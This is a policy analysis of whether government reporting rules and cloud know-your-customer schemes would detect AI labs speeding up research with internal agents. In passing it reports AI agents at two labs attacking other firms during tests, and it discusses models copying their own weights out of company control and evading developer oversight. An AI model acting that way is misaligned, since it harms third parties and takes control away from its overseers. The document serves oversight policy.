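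A higher threshold would mean fewer companies report, but it wouldn't make their reports more informative. Adding benchmarks would be more useful. Article 51 already requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks when technical developments such as "algorithmic improvements" make it necessary. The law firm Pinsent Masons quoted an official who supported both steps and noted that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. If labs also had to report test scores, officials would at least see when a lab's models were improving faster than its chips could explain, though they would still have to work out whether AI was the reason.

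### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out ways for companies to meet the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply, and the European Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information.

The Code's chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk. According to Kwon and Casper, a signatory must write a detailed Model Report when it places a model on the market. For systems it uses only internally, the main document is its Safety and Security Framework, a general account of how it manages risk. The signatory must reassess a model when the model's capabilities change materially, but it decides what counts as material. A lab could describe its safeguards for internal agents in the framework without disclosing how many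 it runs or how much research they do.

Incident reporting covers more, because it applies throughout a model's life cycle. The Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents, including when a model copies its own parameters out of the company's control. But as with the American incident rules, a lab has nothing to report if its agents speed up research without causing an incident.

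### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate general-purpose models and punish violations. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it. It can also demand information and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

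In late August the AI Office used its power to demand information, sending two sets of requests, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One concerned safety and security, including independent evaluations and how providers monitor their models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In October the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received binding requests, according to the German news agency dpa's report in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She spoke after AI systems at the two American companies had attacked other firms during tests. The subjects reported so far do not include how a lab divides its compute or how much of its research AI performs.

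The Commission could try to ask a provider about the pace of its research. It may demand any additional information it needs to establish whether a provider is complying with the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. It would therefore have to connect the pace of research to such a risk, for example by arguing that rapid automated improvement could leave the provider's safety assessments out of date. A lab might reply that the Act regulates the risks of each model, not the speed of the lab's research. If the Commission won that argument, it could ask every few months what share of compute goes to internal agents, and so track a trend that the notices don't show.

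Companies would have good reason to answer accurately, because the Commission can fine them for incorrect or misleading replies. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* describes detailed draft rules for evaluating models, under which providers would have to give access to source code, model weights (the trained parameters) and infrastructure. Access to infrastructure might let an evaluator see what a lab's clusters were running, although the draft grants it for the purpose of evaluating a model.

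The Omnibus added a power to inspect premises and interview people, but according to Mondaq, it applies to certain AI systems, including those a provider builds on its own model. If Apollo is right that a lab's internal research agents are AI systems in service, the AI Office might be able to inspect the lab that runs them. Under the narrow reading, a lab that had never placed its research model on the market could dispute whether the AI Office has any authority over it.

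## What does California's law tell the state about models used only inside a company?

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to any developer that trains a large enough model, even if no one outside the company ever uses it, so the European argument over placing a model on the market does not arise. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to report regularly to the state on the risks of their own use of their models.

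### Who the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. President Biden's order used the same threshold, but the Commerce Department's draft rule left it unclear whether to add together the operations from successive stages of training. California's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

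Heron, the invented model in the European example, used 5.3 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, which is well above the European threshold but only about half of California's. If its developer then used another 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning to make Heron 2, the total would reach 1.03 × 10^26, and Heron 2 would be a frontier model in California. But the state would not find out, because SB 53 does not require companies to report when a model passes the threshold.

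A lab might also run its agents on a small model that it distilled from a larger one. The duties on internal use apply only to frontier models, and the small model is probably not one if training it took fewer than 10^26 operations.

Most of the law's duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that, with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. CalMatters (2025) reported criticism that this leaves out all other companies. Revenue is an odd criterion for detecting internal acceleration, because a well-funded lab with no products could train a model with 10^27 operations and use it for research without earning anything. That lab would still have to report serious incidents, but it would not have to tell the state about its internal use of the model.

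SB 53 uses compute to decide which models it covers, but it does not require anyone to report a compute figure. Compute amounts are not among the ten topics the law lists for a company's safety framework, the seven basic items and four summaries for a report on a new model, or the four items for an incident report.

### What companies publish

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. Two of the ten topics the framework must cover concern internal use. The company must explain how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally", a phrase the law does not define. It must also explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, linked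 this requirement to growing concern about AI systems that evade their controls.

Companies must also publish a transparency report for each new model, but only when they deploy it. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for something other than developing or evaluating it. Companies therefore don't have to publish a report for a model that only their own staff use.

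A company may use a model internally long before releasing it. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). During those six weeks, the internal-use summary was the law's only regular channel for telling the state about such a model.

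### The internal-use summary

A large frontier developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risks from using its frontier models internally. It must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets out in writing. Cal OES, which coordinates California's disaster response, accepts the summaries through a confidential online portal, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

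This duty has a better trigger for detecting internal acceleration than the American order or the EU's notification rule, because reports are due on a schedule. A lab that spent a year running agents and experiments would still have to report to the state, even without a new training run or cluster.

The law is less clear about what happens if the company has made no assessment. It requires a summary of "any" assessment, so read literally, there is nothing to summarise. The duty to make an assessment comes from the company's own framework, and Delaney and colleagues note that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for that framework. The framework must cover internal use, which is one of the ten topics, but it might promise a new assessment only when a model's capabilities change substantially. A lab could then run ten times as many agents on the same model without having to make an assessment, because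 the model's capabilities would not have changed.

Many readers of the law treat the summary as a standing quarterly report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) refers to the "confidential quarterly reports" that companies already have to produce. The state could argue for that reading, because a three-month schedule makes little sense if companies may go a year without an assessment. But the company also chooses the schedule, which must be reasonable and disclosed to the Office but does not need the Office's approval. A company might well defend an annual schedule as reasonable.

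### Does faster research count as a catastrophic risk?

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size and type. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, a frontier model must do at least one of the following:

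- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Doubling research speed is not an incident and harms nobody directly, so it does not meet this definition by itself. Stix and colleagues describe the danger that a company could quietly gain enough power to disrupt democratic government. That would not qualify either, unless it came about through one of the listed acts.

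A company could still connect its use of agents in research to a risk that the law covers. If agents improve a lab's models faster than its safety staff can test them, a model becomes more likely to evade control, and "development" is one of the activities that the definition covers. An assessment of that risk would have to describe how much of the research the agents do. But it would include that information only as evidence about loss of control, and the company would decide whether the risk was material enough to assess.

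Other rules treat automated research as a hazard in itself. According to Delaney and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk that signatories must assess. The Code also requires signatories to describe how they have used a model to develop other models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's updated draft of the FRONTIER Act would add a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement. If California adopted a similar definition, companies would have to address recursive self-improvement in their frameworks, but they could do so without giving any numbers.

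### Who reads the summaries

The Office must let only staff with "a specific need to know" read what companies send, and the summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents. The Legislature's stated reason is that the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill required public disclosure of risk assessments for models used internally, but amendments replaced this with confidential summaries. The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to the same analysis.

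The confidentiality also seems to apply within government. SB 53 lets the Office and the Attorney General pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, federal authorities and other state agencies, but it does not give the same permission for internal-use summaries. A legislator writing a bill on automated research might be unable to read them. The law requires the Office to review incident reports, but not the summaries. From January 2027 the Office must also publish an annual report, but only about incidents.

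As a result, outsiders cannot tell whether a company's summaries mention faster research. In 2026, the public learned about the pace of work at Anthropic from material the company chose to release, including METR's redacted review.

### Would a summary show an acceleration?

Suppose a lab's agents run a fifth of its experiments in January and four-fifths in December, and its research is going twice as fast by the end of the year. The lab sends the state four summaries in that time. All four could be accurate and almost identical, with the company reporting each time that it assessed whether its best model could get around monitoring, that the monitoring covered every agent session, and that the risk was low.

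The summaries fall short because SB 53 does not require them to report any particular quantity. A company could volunteer one, such as the share of its code that agents write, then drop it the next quarter or change how it calculates it. Officials also could not compare two companies, because each would describe its assessment in its own terms.

The reporting schedule would work well if the reports contained more useful information. With reports every three months, the Office would have the three figures it needs within six months, or within two years if a company chose an annual schedule.

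Checking the summaries would be hard because SB 53 gives the Office no power of its own to inspect a lab or demand the full assessment behind a summary. Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of annual revenue. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, credits the law with holding companies to their own commitments but argues that transparency alone is not enough.

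SB 53 does not directly require an outside evaluation, but a company's framework has to explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. Companies have also allowed some outside checks voluntarily. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* reports that in 2026 METR carried out the first assessment of internal-use risk to cover several companies, and that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their strongest internal models. This kind of access could help the state judge a company's summary, but companies can withdraw it.

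An employee might tell the state what a summary leaves out, but SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which are mostly events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who noticed that agents had taken over most of the lab's experiments would probably meet neither condition, though California's general whistleblower law might help if the engineer suspected the company of breaking some other law.

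### What a fuller report would hold

Companies have wide discretion over what to put in an internal-use report, so Delaney and colleagues wrote a guide proposing one format that would satisfy California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice. Under this format, the company has to argue that its most dangerous internal system is acceptably safe, considering both a model that misbehaves and an employee who misuses it. For each, the company covers whether they have the means to do serious harm, the motive to do it, and the opportunity to do it despite the safeguards. It should also give the strongest counterarguments to its conclusions and explain why it left anything out.

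The guide recommends a new report within 14 days if something undermines the earlier argument, such as a more capable model or a serious incident. Otherwise the company reports every three months, because many small changes can add up to a large one. These regular reports would cover an internal model that the lab improves week by week without renaming it.

Most of the material relevant to acceleration appears under "means", where the guide recommends evidence of how much AI contributes to the company's real research. It includes:

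- the share of software engineering tasks in the company's own code that the model can complete;
- the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance;
- compute spent on experiments that AI designed and coded, against experiments that humans did;
- spending on inference for research, against researchers' salaries;
- controlled comparisons of AI alone, humans alone and the two together on the same tasks;
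- surveys that ask staff how much AI speeds up their work.

The second item is another way of reporting algorithmic efficiency. A lab that doubled its efficiency in a year would report a 50% fall in the compute it needed, and one that raised it eightfold would report an 87.5% fall. The third item would help explain the difference by showing whether AI was running the experiments in the faster lab.

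Delaney and colleagues expect detailed reporting of this kind to give governments and the public a leading indicator of accelerating capabilities. That seems right for the compute measures but less certain for the others. They concede that it is hard to define a completed engineering task, or to say how much human review makes the work no longer autonomous. Survey answers also depend heavily on wording. More importantly, the guide is voluntary, and a company that follows it need not include every item in every report. A lab could follow the format, describe its safeguards at length and leave out the measures that would show a change of pace.

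### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. CalMatters reported in December 2025 that the state would rewrite it largely to match California's wording, and by April 2026 Delaney and colleagues found the two texts substantially identical. Like California's law, it requires companies to have a framework that covers internal use and to report on internal-use risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York would therefore face the same uncertainty about "any" assessment, and companies would have the same control over the schedule. A second state agency might ask better questions, but it would start from the same kind of document.

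Illinois has followed the same approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois's law, SB 315, adds annual audits from 2028. The audits could address the weakest part of California's scheme, since an auditor might read the assessment behind a summary and check it against the company's records.

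How much the audits reveal about research speed will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who only checks that a company followed its framework might confirm that it assessed internal use on schedule but not measure how much research its agents do. Even if every audit measured this, Illinois would not have three annual figures until 2030.

### How the law has worked so far

There is little public evidence about the summaries, which are confidential. The fullest study of the law's implementation is *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie report by Scott Singer and colleagues. It describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the basis for them, and government bodies check the claims. A year after the law passed, the report still treats several basic choices as open, including which companies the law should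 cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how the state should sort through incident reports.

Singer and colleagues support the law and call it a critical first step, but they conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement. One of them has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic, so they may be more sympathetic to the law's approach than outsiders would be.

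The attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 put pressure on the reporting rules because SB 53 sets a high threshold for the incidents companies must report, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). For example, companies must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including a wider duty to report loss-of-control incidents and independent verification of companies' frameworks.

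The recommendations, released on 18 November, would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and require developers to disclose the compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The compute disclosure would be quarterly, and the state could also cap the share of compute that goes to AI systems doing AI research. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the plan still needs legislation. The legislature was due to return on 7 December 2026, and an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect as soon as the governor signed it but would need a two-thirds majority in both houses. A bill passed in a special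 session would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended.

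## Would cloud know-your-customer rules notice a lab's own demand?

The American, European and Californian rules all depend on what a lab reports about itself. But AI developers often rent their chips from cloud companies, which keep their own records, at least for billing. A know-your-customer rule would give officials some of those records. Banks already follow similar rules, which require them to identify their clients and report suspicious transactions.

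The Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer rules for cloud companies on 29 January 2024. The draft, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), carried out two presidential orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to make it harder for foreign hackers to hide behind rented American servers. President Biden's order of October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers who train large AI models.

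### What the 2024 proposal required

American cloud companies would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses from all their customers, but verify the identities of only the foreign ones. The duty to report training also covered only foreign customers. A provider would have had 15 days to file a report once it knew of a deal that could result in a foreign customer training a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The Bureau planned to define such models in later notices and mentioned a compute threshold as one possible condition.

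Each report would have identified the customer, given the training run's estimated number of operations, expected start and end dates, and main type of chip, and described how the customer protected the model's weights. The Bureau could then have asked for more information, and the provider would have had 15 days to answer.

For a foreign lab, this report would have been more informative than the quarterly notice the Bureau later proposed for American labs, because that notice did not have to give the number of operations. If a French lab had rented American chips for three large runs in a year, the government would have had three dated figures for training compute. It would still have missed any gains from better methods and any agents the lab used between runs.

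A cloud provider would not have had to file a report on an American lab, even if the lab rented half of the provider's chips and handed its research to AI agents. The Bureau would have required the provider to check the identity of any foreigner who controlled the lab or owned at least a quarter of it, but that check would not have shown how fast the lab's research was moving.

The Bureau took comments until 29 April 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final rule. In January 2025, Trump rescinded Biden's order, which was the basis for the training reports. The identity checks are based on Trump's own 2021 order, so Commerce could revive that part of the proposal more easily.

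### Schemes that would cover American customers

Egan and Heim (2023) had suggested a broader scheme three months earlier in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. It would cover customers based on how much compute they use, whatever their nationality. The initial threshold would be about the number of operations that went into leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. A cloud company would track each customer's running total, with warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached it without passing the checks.

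Every leading American lab would exceed the threshold and go through the checks, but officials already know who these labs are. They would learn something new only if the scheme produced further reports on a customer that had already identified itself, which it could do in two ways.

One report would cover customers who match a "high-risk" profile. Most of the factors Egan and Heim suggest for this profile concern sanctions lists, export controls and ties to hostile countries. They also suggest including requests for far more compute than developers typically use for the best current models, so an American lab that ordered a cluster of record size might match the profile. The report would show officials that the lab was growing, but it would miss a lab that sped up on the chips it already had, because that lab would place no such order.

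The other is monitoring, in which the cloud company would compare a customer's use of the chips with its stated purpose. It would look into a customer who claimed to be running finished models but seemed to be training new ones. A lab's stated purpose would be to develop AI models and serve them to customers, which covers everything it uses the chips for. Egan and Heim also leave inference, which internal agents run on, outside their scheme, though they say governments might one day want to oversee it.

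*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending the American reporting scheme to domestic customers once their use reaches frontier levels, and having cloud companies help verify what those customers tell the government. It also counts a company that runs data centres for its own use as a provider, so that a lab could not avoid the rules by calling its use internal.

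### What a cloud company can see

Heim and colleagues argue that a cloud provider can work out how much compute a customer used and what type of work it ran, such as large-scale training or inference, without reading the customer's code or data.

The amount is the easier of the two, because cloud companies bill in chip-hours (one chip for one hour). Pre-training Heron, the invented model in the European example, took 20,000 chips for 60 days, or 28.8 million chip-hours. Each chip could perform 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour at top speed, so a provider working only from its bills would estimate a total of about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the American threshold. The true figure was 4.1 × 10^25, less than half the threshold, because the chips averaged only 40% of their top speed. To correct its estimate, the provider would also need a log of how busy the chips were.

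Unlike a notice to the European Commission, a cloud provider's bill includes the experiments. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total use could be two to four times the compute for training, since developers refine a system repeatedly. Heron's developer used 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP for everything on its list, including 3.0 × 10^25 for experiments. If its agents tripled the number of experiments and the lab rented extra chips for them, the provider's total would rise to about 1.5 × 10^26. If the lab instead took the chips from some other use, the total would not change.

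To identify the type of work, a provider has to rely on indirect clues:

- Networking. Customers order the fast links that a large training run needs along with the chips, so the provider knows about them from the start.
- Traffic. During training, chips across the whole cluster exchange results at regular intervals. During inference, most of the exchange happens within small groups of chips. Egan and Heim thought traffic patterns could help to tell the two apart, but left the question to later research.
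- Power. Chips in a large run compute and pause in unison, so their power use rises and falls together. Power use for a public chatbot tends to follow people's waking hours.
- Duration. A large run occupies the same chips for weeks, an experiment may last an afternoon, and a service for customers never stops.

Together these clues should separate a large pre-training run from a chatbot service fairly well. They work less well on the rest of a lab's research. Reinforcement learning can look like inference with occasional bursts of training, and a small experiment looks like a training job any smaller company might run. Heim and colleagues say classification is likely to be feasible, but they list customers disguising their work as a remaining challenge.

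Heim and colleagues also concede that a provider cannot verify finer details, such as what data a customer trained on, without access to the customer's code and data. Whether inference serves a paying customer or one of the lab's own agents is a detail of this kind, since the same model may be producing text on the same chips in both cases. Overnight activity would not distinguish them either, because paying customers also run agents through the night. Some cloud companies also sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. Heim and colleagues hope that further research could adapt this technology to let a customer prove a fact about its work without revealing the rest.

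### A shift from customers to research

Suppose an American lab rents 100,000 chips all year, or about 73 million chip-hours a month. Its provider correctly classifies all of the lab's work as either training or inference, and counts small experiments as training. The table shows the lab's use in January and two ways that use might have changed by December.

| Million chip-hours a month | January | December, with many more agents | December, with more agents and experiments |
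|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Experiments | 18 | 18 | 28 |
| Internal agents | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Customers | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| **Provider's record: training** | 38 | 38 | 48 |
| **Provider's record: inference** | 35 | 35 | 25 |
| **Provider's record: total** | 73 | 73 | 73 |

In the first version of December, the lab quadruples the compute for its agents and halves what it gives to customers, and the provider's record does not change. In the second, the provider would notice 10 million chip-hours shift from inference to training. But it would record the same shift if the lab had lost a third of its customer traffic and used the spare chips for a bigger pre-training run, with no help from agents.

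Officials could get usage data quickly enough, because providers measure use continuously and could supply three monthly figures within a quarter. Officials might get warning of large expansions even earlier, since orders of this size usually go through a sales team and not an online form, as Egan and Heim point out.

A provider's record would be more useful as a check on a lab's own account. If the lab in the table had to report its compute allocation, it could not claim to have used 60 million chip-hours in a month when its provider had billed it for 73 million. It also could not misreport much training compute as inference, or the reverse, if the classification was sound. But it could still report its agents' work as service to customers, the falsehood that would matter most here.

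### Labs that own their chips or rent from several companies

The 2024 proposal covered only services that a company offers to a consumer. Google's cloud business would have had to check its outside customers, but Google's own AI researchers might not have counted as consumers. Meta supplies most of its computing power to itself, so it might have had no customers to report. Egan and Heim thought a president would probably have to grant new authority before a scheme could cover this kind of in-house use.

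Heim and colleagues would include a lab's own demand, but the scheme then loses much of its value because the company whose research is in question would be keeping the record. Officials would again have to rely on the lab's word unless they could inspect the meters.

A lab that rents from several cloud providers causes a different problem. Anthropic, for example, has partnerships with both Amazon's cloud and Google's. Suppose the lab in the table ran its agents with one provider and served its customers from another. In the first version of December, one provider would see the lab's inference quadruple and the other would see it fall by half. Anyone who had both records and knew which provider ran the agents would have the figures that a single provider could not supply. But neither provider would know what the other had seen, and the lab could swap its agents and customers between them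 the following month.

Another reason Egan and Heim want cloud companies to share information is to catch customers who split a large project into pieces that each fall below the threshold. Bank customers used to split transactions to stay under the $10,000 daily reporting threshold, until Congress made it a crime. American competition law may limit what rival cloud companies can tell each other. One way around this is private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists. This would identify a lab that rents from both companies, but they would still have to exchange usage figures to add up its total.

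### Where the rules and bills stand

Since 2024, US government work on cloud access has focused on China. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to cloud companies that train models for firms based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo was a red flag for military uses.

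A binding rule followed on 19 November 2026. Until then, the Bureau had advised that its export controls did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will give firms based in the listed countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit can also apply to the combined capacity of linked data centres that share work. The 12-million limit equals roughly 2,400 of the Nvidia A100 chips described earlier, far below the cluster threshold in Biden's order.

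The rule's know-your-customer checks require suppliers to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers belong to the listed countries and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). These checks establish where a customer is headquartered, so an American lab passes them however it uses the chips. The Bureau also imposed a separate licence requirement on chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempted users headquartered in the United States, as Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes.

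Bills in Congress have had the same target. A July 2023 bill would have banned cloud access to controlled chips for users in China and Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban, partly because a provider can cut off a cloud customer's access at any time, but nobody can recall an exported chip.

The Remote Access Security Act would explicitly empower the Bureau to license remote access to controlled chips and to punish violations, as it already can for physical exports. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill addresses foreign adversaries' access, so it would not lead to reports on an American lab's research either. The Senate had still not passed it by 17 November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*, and it will lapse if the Senate does not act before the current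 Congress ends in early January 2027. The Bureau had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed new powers. WilmerHale's lawyers cite this lobbying in describing the November rule as an apparent expansion of the Bureau's authority, and a company challenging the rule in court could make the same point.

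## Can AI agents speed up research without a reportable training run?

Once a lab has trained a model, it can run thousands of copies as research agents without further training. A rule that counts only training compute therefore doesn't count the compute these agents use. How much this matters depends on how much research the agents can do and how much compute they need to do it.

### What a finished model does inside a lab

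An agent works in a loop. A researcher gives the model a task, such as finding out why an experiment keeps crashing. The model reads the request and the relevant files, then writes a command. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another command, and the loop continues until the job is done or a person steps in. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are fragments of text a little shorter than a word on average.

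The model does only inference in this loop, though one of its commands may launch a training job. Kwon and Casper point out that companies can give internal agents powers that customers never get, including launching training runs and calling other AI systems. Staff may also use versions of a model that comply with any request.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers mostly used agents to write research and infrastructure code in January 2026. By August all kinds of use had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring of training runs. Researchers were posting less in one of the main channels for asking other teams for technical support, and one team had stopped holding help sessions. High-level planning was still a tiny part of the agents' output.

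The second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, estimates how often agents succeed without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's September figures relied on an AI classifier to judge success, and researchers may hand over different tasks as the models improve, so the trend is less certain than the precise percentages make it look. Still, an agent that can monitor a run overnight saves researchers time even if it contributes no research ideas.

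Very little of this counts towards a legal total.

| Use of the finished model | EU total for a model | California total for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code, answering questions, watching runs | No | No |
| Designing and launching experiments | No, if the model improves only through lessons learnt by humans | Only the training of each trial model, towards that trial model's own total |
| Generating training data | Yes, if the data is private | Not mentioned in the law |

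The main exception is in the EU, where the compute used to generate private synthetic training data counts toward a model's total. If agents wrote enough of this data, the next model's reported compute would rise. Regulators could not tell from that figure whether an agent or an engineer had decided what to write, and a lab whose agents mostly fix bugs would report no more compute than before.

### How little of a lab's research compute goes to final runs

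Even before agents became common, most research compute went to work that the reporting rules would not have recorded. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, broke down OpenAI's 2024 spending using press reports of documents the company had shown investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute whose cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch assumed a two-year period, which makes the full research compute cost $2 billion. It then combined research and training, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them, for a total of $5 billion in research and development.

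To find the share that went to final training runs, Epoch estimated the cost of each model that OpenAI released or announced in the year to the end of March 2025. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it multiplied the likely number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price of a chip. For the rest, it started from estimates of their training compute. The total came to about $500 million, or a tenth of the research and development bill. The other $4.5 billion or so paid for trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

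These figures are rough. The investor documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection, and the estimate for GPT-4.5 depends on a cluster that could have had 40,000 to 100,000 chips. But two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses their stock market filings to estimate how much of their R&D compute spending went on final runs. It puts the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, against 9.6% for OpenAI. About 40% of MiniMax's training spending went on a single video model, and without that model family its share for final runs falls to about 12%.

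Spending figures understate the share of a lab's compute that the law would count, for two reasons. First, chips are busier in a final run than in experiments, where they may sit idle while an engineer looks for a bug. If final runs used 30% of a chip's top speed and everything else used 15%, the 9.6% of spending that OpenAI put into final runs would be about 17% of the FLOP. Second, the Commission would also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which Epoch leaves out of the final run. These corrections would have to be much larger to make the reportable share most of a lab's research compute.

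There is no comparable breakdown for 2026. Epoch AI put OpenAI's research and development compute at a projected $9 billion for 2025, without dividing it up. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports two percentages that Anthropic released for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI drove.

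Those percentages imply that AI-driven research used at most about half of the lab's research compute that week. For every 100 units of research compute, 6 went to safety. If AI-driven research had used 60 units, 12% of those 60 would have been 7.2 units of safety work, more than the lab did in total. The true share could be far lower, and one week in July doesn't show whether it was rising or falling.

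OpenAI's account shows how quickly a lab can move compute. On 7 August the company restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concluded that compute under new controls will naturally go to other uses within research. A lab that postponed a reportable run could likewise reassign the chips to experiments and agents within days, and a notice about the postponed run would not show where the chips went.

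### What 30,000 agents use in a year

Anthropic said in September that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. It did not publish how much compute they used, but a rough estimate can assume that each agent produces 50 tokens a second, day and night, and that each token takes 10^12 FLOP. That is about right for a model that uses 500 billion parameters per token, with one multiplication and one addition for each parameter.

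30,000 agents × 50 tokens × 10^12 FLOP = 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so a year's work by 30,000 agents takes 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is less than half the compute of one training run at the American and Californian threshold.

The answer is the product of the three numbers, so changing any of them tenfold changes it tenfold. The important question is which could plausibly be wrong by that much.

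The count of agents is the most reliable figure, although it leaves out Anthropic's other platforms, and companies may count agents differently. OpenAI measures agent time in eight-hour workdays. By October its agents were working 5.7 of these per researcher per day, up from 0.5, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At that rate, a lab with 2,000 researchers would have an average of 3,800 agents running at any time, about an eighth of Anthropic's figure.

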